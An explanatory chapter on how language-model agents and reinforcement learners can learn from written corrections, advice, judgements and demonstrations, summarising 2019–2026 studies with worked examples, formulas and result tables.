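A language-model agent edits a settings file without opening it and breaks a program. Its user writes, "You should have checked the file first." The agent can act on this at once, because the comment is now part of the text it responds to. In the next conversation the comment is gone, and the agent is as likely as before to edit a file it hasn't opened.

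In 2026 several research groups published ways to make users' written corrections last by training the model's weights on them. The model itself infers what a comment implies for its next words, so the user doesn't need to see any probabilities or write a rule in a formal language.

### From a comment to a change in the weights

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and these probabilities are its policy. A comment changes them in five steps:

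1. The agent acts. Here, it writes a command that edits the file.
2. A reply arrives, either from the user or from a program, such as an error message.
3. A language model turns the reply into a hint, for example "Read the file before editing it." Some methods skip this step and use the reply as it stands.
4. The same model runs again on the original request, now with the hint added. In the basic method it writes nothing new and only computes how probable each token of the old answer would have been with the hint there from the start.
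5. Training moves the probabilities without the hint towards the probabilities with it.

Researchers call this self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities, and here both are the same model. Suppose these are the probabilities, invented for the purpose, at the point where the agent chose its command:

| Next token | Without the hint | With the hint | Log-ratio |
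|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| open | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| ask | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. For "open" it is log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or about 1.1. In general, for the token *y<sub>i</sub>* that follows the request *x* and the earlier tokens *y*<sub><*i*</sub>, with hint *h*,

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, h, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

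Training makes a token more likely if its log-ratio is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each update changes the probabilities only slightly, so the agent may need many such corrections to get near the target of 0.6.

The agent wrote "edit". A method that scores only the tokens the agent wrote would learn from this attempt that "edit" was a poor choice but not that "open" was a better one, even though the comment conveyed both. The agent would be in much the same position as the can-collecting robot after it was told "bad". Some methods therefore compare several likely tokens at each position.

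### Replies from real users

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used people's replies directly, without extracting a hint. In one example, a user gets a draft email and then asks for a formal, professional rewrite. When that message is added to the original request, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" become much less probable, so training discourages them.

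They trained on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than with the models being trained. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
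| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations came from the roughly 3% of WildChat in which users complained, corrected the model or asked for a revision. Even these conversations produced only small gains, and random ones produced almost none. But the users' messages seem to have caused the gains. On general requests, a smaller model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 with this method, but fell to 18.9 when the model learned to imitate the replies in the same conversations.

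### Ratings and hints from the same reply

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that works on its user's computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind the assistant while people use it. After each action, another language model, the judge, receives the action and whatever came next, and produces up to two signals.

The evaluative signal is a rating of +1, −1 or 0. The directive signal is a hint, which the judge writes only if the reply contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" yields a rating and no hint, while the comment about the file yields both. The training objective adds them with equal weight:

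$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}$$

The rating pushes every token of the answer in the same direction. The hint can discourage one word and leave the next alone.

Hints can also affect the model too strongly, so the system limits them in two ways. The judge writes three candidate hints, and the system keeps the one that changes the model's list of most likely tokens the least. The system also caps each log-ratio, at 1 in the main experiments, and multiplies it by the token's probability without the hint. In the example, "open" gets 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 and "edit" gets −0.85 × 0.7 = −0.59. The cap matters because a few log-ratios are extreme. In a test on tool use, half of the agent's answers ended up hitting the length limit without the cap, compared with a fifth with it.

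The users in the main experiments were simulated. Qwen3-32B played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The first message of a session never mentioned the preference. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row, averaged over five runs:

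| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints alone were the slowest method. A hint carries far more information than a rating, but many replies contain no correction, so the agent gets hints less often than ratings. Scoring only the tokens the agent had written did no better, at 31.0 sessions with a shared model. Choosing among candidate hints at random also cancelled their benefit. With a larger model, random choice took 16.1 sessions, compared with 12.5 for the usual choice and 15.8 for ratings alone.

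The memory tools save notes and add them to later requests, without changing any weights. When each user had a separate model, the tools were as fast as training on average, and faster for the student (13.4 sessions with Mem0, compared with 19.2 with training). But training avoids the extra text that notes add to every request.

The preferences were simple. The student objected to bold text and numbered lists, the assistant wanted at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted phrases such as "well done!". The experiment is therefore decent evidence that replies can teach an agent a style, but much weaker evidence that they can teach it working habits, such as checking a file before editing it. Wang and colleagues also trained agents to use tools and graphical interfaces, with programs supplying the replies. Adding the judge's ratings of single steps to the final reward raised scores from 0.19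 to 0.25 on tool use and from 0.31 to 0.33 on interfaces.

### Text feedback against a single reward

A reward for a wrong answer does not show where the error is. If the learner almost never succeeds, nearly all its rewards are the same and it has little to learn from. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether written critiques help. The learner was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was Qwen3 with 235 billion. They scored only first attempts, made without a critique, because users want a good answer the first time.

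In self-distillation, one of the two methods they tried, the learner answers, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more likely as a response to the original question, whereas in OpenClaw-RL the model rescores its old answer. Self-distillation weights each second answer in proportion to its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts is right and all four second attempts are, each second answer gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average of the second attempts, which is more usual, would give 1 − 1 = 0, so the learner would gain nothing from the critiques even though every answer given after them was right.

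The other method, feedback modelling, adds a task to ordinary reward training: the learner has to predict the critique of its own answer.

| Task | Reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
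| LitBench (stories, scored 1–10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were very large on puzzles and small on mathematics. Self-distillation did clearly worse when the critic could only tell the learner whether its answer was correct, which suggests that the content of the critiques mattered. Showing the learner critiques and rewarding both attempts left its first-attempt score on Knights and Knaves at 35.2%, no better than reward alone.

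However, the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, and its critiques can contain knowledge that the learner lacks. Part of the gain may therefore come from using a stronger model as the critic rather than from giving feedback in words.

The same approach can work on tasks with no single right answer. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to act like people in ten kinds of social task, with a model as the judge. Adding written feedback to the reward worked better than reward alone on eight of them, and slightly worse on the other two, playing characters from novels and imitating students' mistakes in maths.

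Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, studied what written feedback should contain. A small model solved maths problems and a larger one wrote the feedback. Average accuracy was 19.7% with only a reward, 30.6% with a complete reference solution as feedback, and 35.8% with a critique that followed the small model's own steps. The test had only 30 problems, and the figures are each method's best score during training, so the gap between the last two could be partly due to chance.

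The token-by-token analysis is more convincing than the scores. A reference solution is worded differently from the learner's answer throughout, so using it as the hint made nearly every token of that answer less probable, even when the whole answer was right. The critiques worked because the critic copied out the correct steps and rewrote only the wrong one. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without copying the step, training still made the correct step less probable. People seldom copy out the parts they approve of, so a program may have to do it for them.

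### Where in a long task a hint helps

An agent that handles a customer's request may take a dozen turns and fail because of one. In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a test without training in which a model reviewed each failed run, picked out a faulty turn and wrote a hint for it. They then gave the agent the same hint either at the start of a new run or just before the faulty action.

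| Benchmark | Gain with the hint at the start | Gain with the hint at the faulty turn |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 (calling functions) | 2.7 points | 8.7 points |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |

The comparison somewhat favours the later placement, since an agent that starts afresh may never reach the situation the hint was about. Still, the faulty turns were spread widely during training, with 37% in the first three turns, 45% in turns four to eight, and the rest later. The share after turn eight grew from 14% to 24.5% as the agent stopped making early mistakes.

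Training on up to three chosen turns per failed run also worked better than OpenClaw-RL's method of writing hints for every turn. The success rate on BFCL v3 was 41.9%, compared with 28.3% for hints on every turn, and each training step took less than half as long.

The point where an error becomes visible is often the wrong place for the hint. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent that looked up a made-up customer name instead of asking for the real one. The tool returned only "user not found". When that message was used as the hint, the training signal fell mostly on the invented name, but when a written diagnosis was used, it fell on the decision to use that tool. Across all turns where the agent had picked the wrong tool, written diagnoses raised the share of the signal on the tool's name from 2.2% to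 37.6%.

Longer hints can lower an agent's success rate. When Liu and colleagues used a complete successful run as the hint at every turn, success in the shop fell from 27.2% to 22.5%, below the untrained agent's rate. The model with the hint favoured the successful run's next action, even when the agent was in a different situation. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports that an existing self-distillation method had a similar drop, from 30.4% to 22.5%, when given fuller feedback than the environment's own responses.

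With short diagnoses, the shop agent reached 34.9%. Training on rewards alone reached 33.2% and needed eight attempts at each task instead of one.

### How often hints are wrong

The agent had written those diagnoses itself. One of the researchers checked 75 of them by hand:

| Quality of the hint | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct | 58.6% |
| Partly correct | 9.3% |
| Incorrect | 17.3% |
| Empty or useless | 14.7% |

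Some hints relied on information that only became available later in the run. Others wrongly attributed an earlier mistake to the latest turn, or contained confident but unsupported corrections.

Surprisingly, an agent can improve from flawed hints, probably because a wrong hint only shifts some probabilities on one turn. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the agent to copy the corrected actions in the hints, its success rate in the shop was 29.1%, because it learned to imitate the wrong corrections too.

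Yeo and colleagues report a much higher figure: 90.7% of the turns their method chose were relevant to the failure, as judged by another model, GPT-5.4-mini. But this measures whether the hint was placed sensibly, not whether its content was right. When GPT-5.4-mini picked out faulty turns independently, it chose exactly the same turn as the method for 85.4% of execution errors but only 57.4% of reasoning errors. Better hints also raised success on BFCL v3, from 41.9% to 48.6% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote them.

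Errors can build up if the agent keeps learning from its own notes. *ECOS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the results of different commands in similar situations and gives more weight to hints that favour the commands that turned out better. This resembles weighting an adviser by accuracy, except that each hint has its own weight. On unfamiliar household tasks in a text game, two small agents trained this way beat reward-only training by 11.0 and 7.6 points.

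Developers can also test feedback with little compute before training on it. Feedback that doesn't help a model when it is in the prompt is unlikely to help after training, when it is no longer there. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) measured how much six kinds of hint improved a model's code when the hint was in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, each extra point of accuracy with the hint present was associated with about 1.5 extra points after training.

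Hints that help a model while it has them don't always teach it much through training. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) took maths problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128. The model did clearly better with hints, but having it rescore its own attempts with the hints and training on those scores taught it almost nothing. In the example of the settings file, an agent that never opens the file never writes about what it found there, so the hinted model has no such text to score. Hao and colleagues had the hinted model rewrite only the faulty part of an attempt and trained on the rewrite, which improved results on a shopping task by 5.6% over the best alternative.

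### What model-written hints can show about human ones

Models wrote the hints and critiques in all these experiments, except for the raw WildChat messages and the output of programs. The computation is the same whoever the author is, so the results show that ordinary sentences can change an agent's later behaviour and that their placement and wording matter, but not that people would write such sentences. A model can review every turn of a thousand failed runs, follow a long template and copy out the correct steps, while a user who has just lost a settings file writes one line, probably about the damage.

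However, a person may know things that no model could work out from reviewing the run, such as that a colleague changed the file that morning. The benefit from a stronger hint writer suggests that an expert's comments could help more than the agent's own, if each comment is attached to the right turn.

Simulated users are also easier to learn from than real ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues had a model play a user who answered every time and always wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 200 exchanges, the trained agent's summaries won over 95% of comparisons with the original model's, but the model that played the user also judged the comparisons. In *MIMESIS* (2026), coaching notes for the agent draw on a simulated user's private thoughts as well as its replies. The paper makes clear that these thoughts are generated text, not observations of a person's mind. Sun and colleagues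 point out that simulated people tend to be too alike.

### Misread, mistaken and conflicting users

The judge in OpenClaw-RL treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction, but the user may only have lost the first answer. Messages on a new topic seem to be less of a problem. When a user followed an email draft with "What is 27*4?", Kleine Buening and colleagues found log-ratios close to zero throughout the draft. This finding comes from a small set of illustrative conversations, and the poor results with random chats suggest that irrelevant replies still do some harm. If a user gives up without replying, there is no message to learn from.

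A model can also understand a reply correctly but apply it too broadly. The user who wanted a formal email may have wanted it only that once, for a particular client. Training attaches the correction to the original request, so later drafts to close colleagues may become stiffer too. The same problem arose with the robot that was told to recharge, because the person hadn't said when the instruction applied.

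Mistaken users are a more serious worry. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the prompt instructs the model to use the later message as a guide, but doesn't include an instruction to check whether the user is right. A model that is sure of a fact might shift its probabilities very little in response to a false correction, but nothing guarantees this. When a simulated user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the agent soon followed, which is desirable for matters of taste but not for matters of fact. Kleine Buening and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, warn that hostile users could exploit such training. The simulated users in both studies asked for what they liked, so they couldn't be mistaken, and the experiments don't measure the damage a mistaken user would do.

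Checking hints against outcomes, as *ECOS* does, would catch some false corrections, but it can't settle a disagreement about style, where the only outcome to check against is whether the user is pleased.

In OpenClaw-RL, three users with different preferences successfully shared one model, which learned faster from their combined feedback. But they also asked for different tasks, so the agent could tell from the request which preference applied. Two users with opposite preferences would pull a shared model in opposite directions, and the flipped preference suggests that the model would follow whoever had written most recently. Compatible preferences are easier to combine, and an agent that learned three of them in turn kept all three. Giving each user a separate model avoids the conflict, but the agent then learns more slowly. Wang and colleagues add that a model trained on one person's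 conversations may contain that person's private information, which makes it worth stealing.

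## Advice compared with rewards and demonstrations

A person can teach an agent by naming actions, judging what the agent does, performing the task or explaining what a good result looks like. One way to compare these methods is by how much information each signal contains. Advice contains the most, but this measure leaves out most of what makes teaching hard for people.

### Counting bits

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) use the number of bits in each kind of feedback to explain why naming an action should help an agent more than judging one "right" or "wrong". One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, so a judgement of "right" or "wrong" carries at most 1 bit. Naming one of eight equally likely actions answers three such questions, so it carries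 log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Mistakes reduce the count. Suppose an adviser names the right one of *n* equally likely actions with probability *p* and spreads the errors evenly over the others. Each piece of advice then carries

$$I = \log_2 n - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2(n-1)$$

bits. Here *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the doubt about whether the adviser is right, and the last term is the doubt about which other action is best if the adviser is wrong. With eight actions and 60% accuracy, that is 3 − 0.97 − 1.12 = 0.91 bits. For a judgement, *n* is 2 and the last term disappears, so 90% accuracy gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The adviser who is wrong four times in ten tells the agent more than the judge who is wrong once in ten, and would have to drop to about 48% accuracy before the two were level.

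Even 0.53 overstates how informative the judge's feedback is, because it assumes that half of the judged actions are right. A beginner choosing at random among eight actions is right only one time in eight, so it can expect to hear "wrong" nearly every time and learns little from hearing it.

| Signal | Bits without errors | Bits with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Naming one of eight actions | 3.00 | 0.91 (60% accurate) |
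| Judging an agent that is right half the time | 1.00 | 0.53 (90% accurate) |
| Judging an agent that is right one time in eight | 0.54 | 0.25 (90% accurate) |

By the same calculation, a demonstration of 50 steps could carry 150 bits. It usually carries much less, because the steps are not independent. If a driver accelerates right for 25 steps and then left for 25, the agent mostly learns when to switch direction.

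The count relies on two unsafe assumptions, that every signal is equally easy to give and that the adviser knows the answer. For example, many people can tell that a dance step looks wrong but cannot say which way the foot should have gone. The count also leaves out how long a signal stays useful and whether the agent can interpret it.

The count has less experimental support than it may appear to have. Griffith and colleagues tested their policy-shaping method with a simulated adviser that labelled actions right or wrong, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the method as learning from evaluative feedback. Its success is therefore evidence for a better way of interpreting judgements. Bignold and colleagues, however, describe the adviser as naming actions and take the method's success as evidence for action advice.

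### Twenty students and a car in a valley

Bignold and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two methods with human teachers. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each taught an agent to solve the hill-climbing task Mountain Car. Ten students pressed a key to choose left or right, and the agent always obeyed. The other ten pressed a key to approve or disapprove of the agent's last action, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. Each step lasted half a second, but students could change this, and they could choose not to press a key. Each student taught for one session and stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they no longer wanted to continue.

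The agent could also coast, but the students who named actions could choose only left or right. Both groups therefore sent at most 1 bit per key press, so any difference between them came from how people used the keys.

| Measure | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Almost twice as high for action advice | Far below 0.001 (*t* = 14.58) |
| Number of steps with input | More than twice as many for action advice | 0.037 |
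| Share of available steps with input | Almost twice as high for action advice | 0.110 |
| How well the agent seemed to follow (self-report) | Higher for action advice | 0.115 |
| Understanding of the task before starting (self-report) | Higher for judgements | 0.054 |

Bignold and colleagues counted a result as significant if its *p*-value was no higher than 0.1146, mainly citing the small number of participants. This threshold equals the *p*-value for how well the agent seemed to follow, and a threshold that matches one of the results offers little protection against chance findings. Under the usual threshold of 0.05, only the first two rows of the table remain significant. The evidence that people who name actions are more accurate is very strong for this task, and the evidence that they are more engaged is moderate.

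Action advice was almost twice as accurate as the judgements. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the judgements were right at most a little over half the time. That is about as accurate as guessing, and judgements that are right half the time carry no information. The students could presumably tell left from right, so something must have altered their judgements before they reached the agent.

The likeliest explanation is delay. Suppose the car is rolling right and should keep accelerating right for the next ten steps. Someone who presses "right" one step late still gives correct advice. A judgement that arrives one step late attaches to a different action, and an untrained agent changes its action almost at random. If it picks each of its three actions equally often and one of them is correct, a perfect judge who is always one step late will be right with probability

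$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac59$$

or 56% of the time. That is close to what the trial implies. The pattern of errors fits too. Mistakes in action advice clustered in the middle of the valley, where the correct direction changes, while mistaken judgements appeared all over.

Delay would harm judgements less if the agent paused after each action, and would harm action advice more if the best action changed at every step. Mountain Car suits action advice because the agent does not pause and the best action often stays the same from one step to the next.

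The researchers also removed the main difficulty of giving action advice by explaining the solution to the students beforehand, which was to accelerate in the direction the car was already moving. Students who named actions could follow this rule without noticing which action the agent chose. Students who judged the agent's actions had to work out the same answer and compare it with the agent's choice in the same half-second. If the students hadn't known the solution, judging might have been easier than naming actions, since they could at least see whether the car was getting higher.

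On average, 66% of the judgements were positive, and every student's share was at least 57%. Bignold and colleagues call anything above 50% a positive bias, consistent with what Thomaz and colleagues had seen in Sophie's Kitchen. But 50% is the right benchmark only if half of the agent's actions deserve praise. An untrained agent choosing among three actions deserves praise less often than that, and a trained agent deserves it nearly always. The learning method COACH avoids this problem by interpreting "good" as "better than what you usually do". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* identifies this interpretation as a central insight of this line of work.

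### A spoken direction that lasts

Naming an action at every step is tedious, and a person who tells a walker to go right usually means for more than one step. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) built an agent that treats a spoken direction like a push. The agent keeps going that way until the push wears off, as if slowed by friction, and then makes its own decisions again.

The designer sets the friction by choosing how many steps each word should last:

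$$S = \Delta t \times U$$

Here Δ*t* is the desired time between pieces of advice, for which Krening and Feigh suggest 2 to 8 seconds, and *U* is the number of steps the agent takes per second. At two steps per second, advice meant to last 2.5 seconds covers five steps. The agent also stores the advised direction for each square it crosses while following the advice, and follows that direction again whenever it returns to the square. New advice replaces old, so a person can correct a mistake by speaking again.

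In the test game, the agent had to find an injured person and carry them out of a building with a radiation leak. When a program gave it only two pieces of advice, "down" and "right", the agent finished in ten steps on every attempt. With four pieces, it took a 12-step route that avoided the radiation. The longer route earned a slightly lower reward (100 instead of 102), but a person might well prefer it. Each piece of advice was one of four directions and so carried at most 2 bits of information, but it helped this much because it applied to five steps and the agent remembered it.

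Lasting advice worked badly when a program simulated the human adviser and gave advice on a random 20% of steps. The agent did better at first, then spent many attempts walking into walls. It had stored a direction for a square where a wall blocked that direction, and the program was slow to replace it. A person watching would have corrected the advice at once. Krening and Feigh point out that if they had relied on this simulation, they might have dropped a feature that suits people.

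They then had 24 people, aged 18 to 62, train two agents each. One used Newtonian Action Advice and responded to "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other used policy shaping, and people could judge it in any words they liked. A sentiment analyser sorted those words into praise and criticism. Half of the participants began with each agent.

The agent that received action advice earned more reward (*p* < 0.001), needed fewer steps, and took less time to train. Participants found it less frustrating (*p* = 0.005), more intelligent, and clearer about how it used their input. They gave both agents about the same number of inputs.

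The two agents differed in too many ways for the comparison to show whether advice is better than judgements. The advice agent obeyed immediately, remembered the advice, and kept applying each word for several steps. The judgement agent treated each judgement as evidence about a single action and relied on a sentiment analyser, a tool that had often misread game advice in Krening's earlier work. A judgement agent that responded visibly to every comment might have been much less annoying.

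The participants' own explanations support the same conclusion. They were frustrated by feeling powerless, not being able to see how the agent used their input, complicated instructions, and having to wait for a response. None of them mentioned reward or training time. Krening and Feigh had also found that people get frustrated when an agent follows advice only some of the time, because it seems to ignore them. Methods that protect an agent from bad advice in this way can therefore frustrate the people advising it. Newtonian Action Advice instead relies on the person to notice the mistake and overrule it. In squares with stored advice, the agent never tries anything else, so it cannot learn that the advice was poor.

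### When and how to ask

People respond differently when a system prompts them than when they speak up themselves. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried. Participants judged whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group could give a judgement whenever they wanted, while the other was asked for one after every third crate the robot delivered.

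| | When they wanted | When prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of judgements | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Positive judgements | 78% | 93% |

Prompting nearly doubled the number of judgements without a detectable increase in mental workload. But volunteered judgements agreed much more closely than prompted ones with people's later reports of how safe they had felt. A robot can pass too close but have delivered its crate by the time the question appears, so the person presses the thumbs-up. The question's wording may also have contributed, since a safety stop prevented every collision and the distance was in that sense always "sufficient". The robot did not learn from these judgements, so the trial does not show whether the difference would affect learning.

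Volunteered feedback has its own weakness. Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four other people who had given no feedback at all.

The form of the question matters even more to people who tire easily. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move around them, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. All ten watched videos of the robot and used three methods, in varying order.

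| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Choosing between pairs of settings | 30 min (the limit) | About 41 of 153 pairs |
| Saying or typing what they thought | 6 min 16 s | Yes |

Comparing pairs was by far the most tiring method. The test put it at a disadvantage by asking about all 153 possible pairs of 18 settings. Someone with consistent preferences could find their favourite in 17 comparisons, using a knockout. The researchers asked about every pair because preferences can be circular, and because a person may like a fast robot and a silent robot but not one that is both.

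Free comments scored much better than comparisons on every measure of workload. The difference between comments and the questionnaire was smaller, with comments requiring less mental and physical demand but slightly more effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher effort and frustration to one participant who had just finished the comparisons. They did not test whether the comments produced better robot behaviour than the questionnaire. All the participants could speak or type, and a questionnaire with large buttons might be easier for someone who has difficulty doing either.

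Easier ways of giving advice can be less precise. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 11 people without mobility limitations told a robot how its arm should press against their own arm or abdomen. They could either describe what they felt or set the amount of pressure with controls. Ten preferred describing, which also took less mental effort, but after a description such as "a bit too hard", the robot has to estimate how much to reduce the pressure.

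The number of answers per minute is a poor guide to effort. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning compared an agent's runs either in pairs or in groups on a visual display. They expressed 86.7% more preferences with groups in the same time, and the resulting agent was better in seven of ten sessions. This is encouraging for comparisons, but the participants were experts who could read such a display.

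### Showing instead of telling

A demonstration supplies an action for every step and needs no words, so it is the natural way to teach a movement that is hard to describe. But someone has to be able to perform the task using whatever controls the robot has.

Those controls take practice. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 students of computer science or engineering, half of them experienced in training robots, practised with each of three devices until they felt confident, then recorded demonstrations. The effort also depends heavily on the device. *DexDirect* (2026) compares guiding a robot arm by hand with two systems for controlling it from a distance. Average workload scores were 2.01 for hand-guiding and 3.08 and 3.81 for the remote systems. Hand-guiding nearly halved the frustration score compared with the better remote system, from 2.79 to 1.47. Although people had to push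 the arm around, they did not have to translate their own movements into the robot's while watching for errors.

How hard it is to give a demonstration depends on the device used to give it. Guiding a robot arm by hand may be easier than explaining the same movement in words, but nobody could hand-guide the four-legged ant that Watkins and colleagues' coaches steered by clicking on waypoints.

Demonstrations and action advice both require the teacher to provide the best action. *CueLearner* (2025) tries to relax this requirement with relative feedback. The teacher indicates only how to improve on what the agent did, through simple multiple-choice answers such as "further left". Such an answer is more informative than "wrong", but the teacher doesn't have to specify the exact angle. A person who can see that a throw fell short can give this feedback without knowing how hard the robot should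 have thrown.

An agent can surpass its teacher if it also learns from rewards, whether the teacher gives demonstrations or advice. Without rewards, an agent that copies movements or obeys instructions has no way to find out that a shorter route exists. Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man students learned from rewards as well as advice, and they overtook the weaker teachers who had advised them.

Advice can address situations that demonstrations rarely include. A good driver seldom skids, so an agent that learns from that driver's demonstrations usually sees no example of how to recover. An adviser who watches the agent drive will see it skid and can comment on it. Human takeovers combine advice's focus on the agent's own mistakes with demonstration, since the person takes control only when the agent gets into trouble and demonstrates from there.

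### What to do, or what matters

People can use language to give an instruction ("take that one") or to describe what is valuable ("the green ones are good"). In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when each is more useful, using mushroom picking as an example.

A tourist visits patches that each contain three different mushrooms and picks one mushroom from every patch. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features: green is worth 2, blue −2, spots 1, stripes −1, and red and plain 0. Only the tourist's guide knows these values, but the guide can see only the first patch and can say only one thing.

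Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1). The instruction "Take the spotted red one" earns the tourist 1 there. Only a third of later patches have a spotted red mushroom, and the tourist guesses in the rest, so the instruction earns an average of 0.25 per later patch. The description "Green is worth 2" doesn't help in the first patch, where the tourist has to guess and earns an average of −0.33. But about three-quarters of later patches contain something green, and the description earns an average of 1.29 per later patch.

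| Patches visited | Total with the instruction | Total with the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.52 |

Instructions suit an agent under close supervision, and descriptions suit one that will soon be on its own.

People seem to match the type of advice to how long the learner will use it, without being told to. In an online experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit one patch and descriptions to those who would visit more. Sumers and colleagues then gave these messages to simulated learners. After 25 choices, a learner with no message had lost 12.14 points compared with perfect play. A learner that took the message literally had lost 10.23, and one that also inferred why the participant had chosen it, given how many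 patches the tourist would visit, had lost 9.42.

The last learner did best because it could infer more from a message than its literal content. A guide who says "take the spotted red one" has looked at the alternatives and rejected them. Similarly, if someone tells the can-collecting robot "recharge now" instead of "always recharge when you're low", the robot could infer that they may be thinking only of the present moment.

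The mushroom-picking task is much simpler than most reinforcement learning problems. Each choice is independent, so the tourist never has to plan, and the learners already knew what "green" and "spotted" meant. Each patch also has only three mushrooms, so a description often singles out the best one. Descriptions would be less effective for single visits if there were a hundred options.

Descriptions also did well in a larger comparison, in which programs gave the feedback instead of people. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, including walking and motorway driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions, and each set contained 10,000 items. The two kinds that used descriptions generally gave the best results,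 but demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

In the comparison by Metz and colleagues, a "description" was the average reward for a cluster of similar states and actions, calculated from the true reward function. Few people could assign a number such as 3.7 to a particular combination of joint angles and speeds. The study compared equal numbers of items, but 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far longer than 10,000 ratings. Simulated raters are also more consistent than people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to runs that had earned similar rewards, but agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

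### Words together with a push

When a person in a semi-autonomous car steers away from a traffic cone, the car also moves out of the centre of its lane and perhaps towards a puddle. The steering alone does not show which of these the person wanted. If the person says "stay away from the cones", the reason is clear but the distance is not. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the steering with the verbal instruction.

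The car keeps a weight θ for each feature of its driving, such as distance from cones or position in the lane. When the person steers and speaks, a language model estimates which features the sentence is about, how much each weight should change (μ), and how confident it can be given the wording. The system then updates each weight:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\sigma^2}{\Lambda\sigma^2+1}\,\Delta\Phi + \frac{1}{\Lambda\sigma^2+1}\,\mu$$

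ΔΦ is how much the steering changed that feature. σ² is large when the wording is vague, which gives the steering more influence. Λ is large for features the sentence was not about, which keeps their weights close to their previous values. So if the person mentions only cones, the weight on puddles hardly changes, even though the steering took the car towards a puddle.

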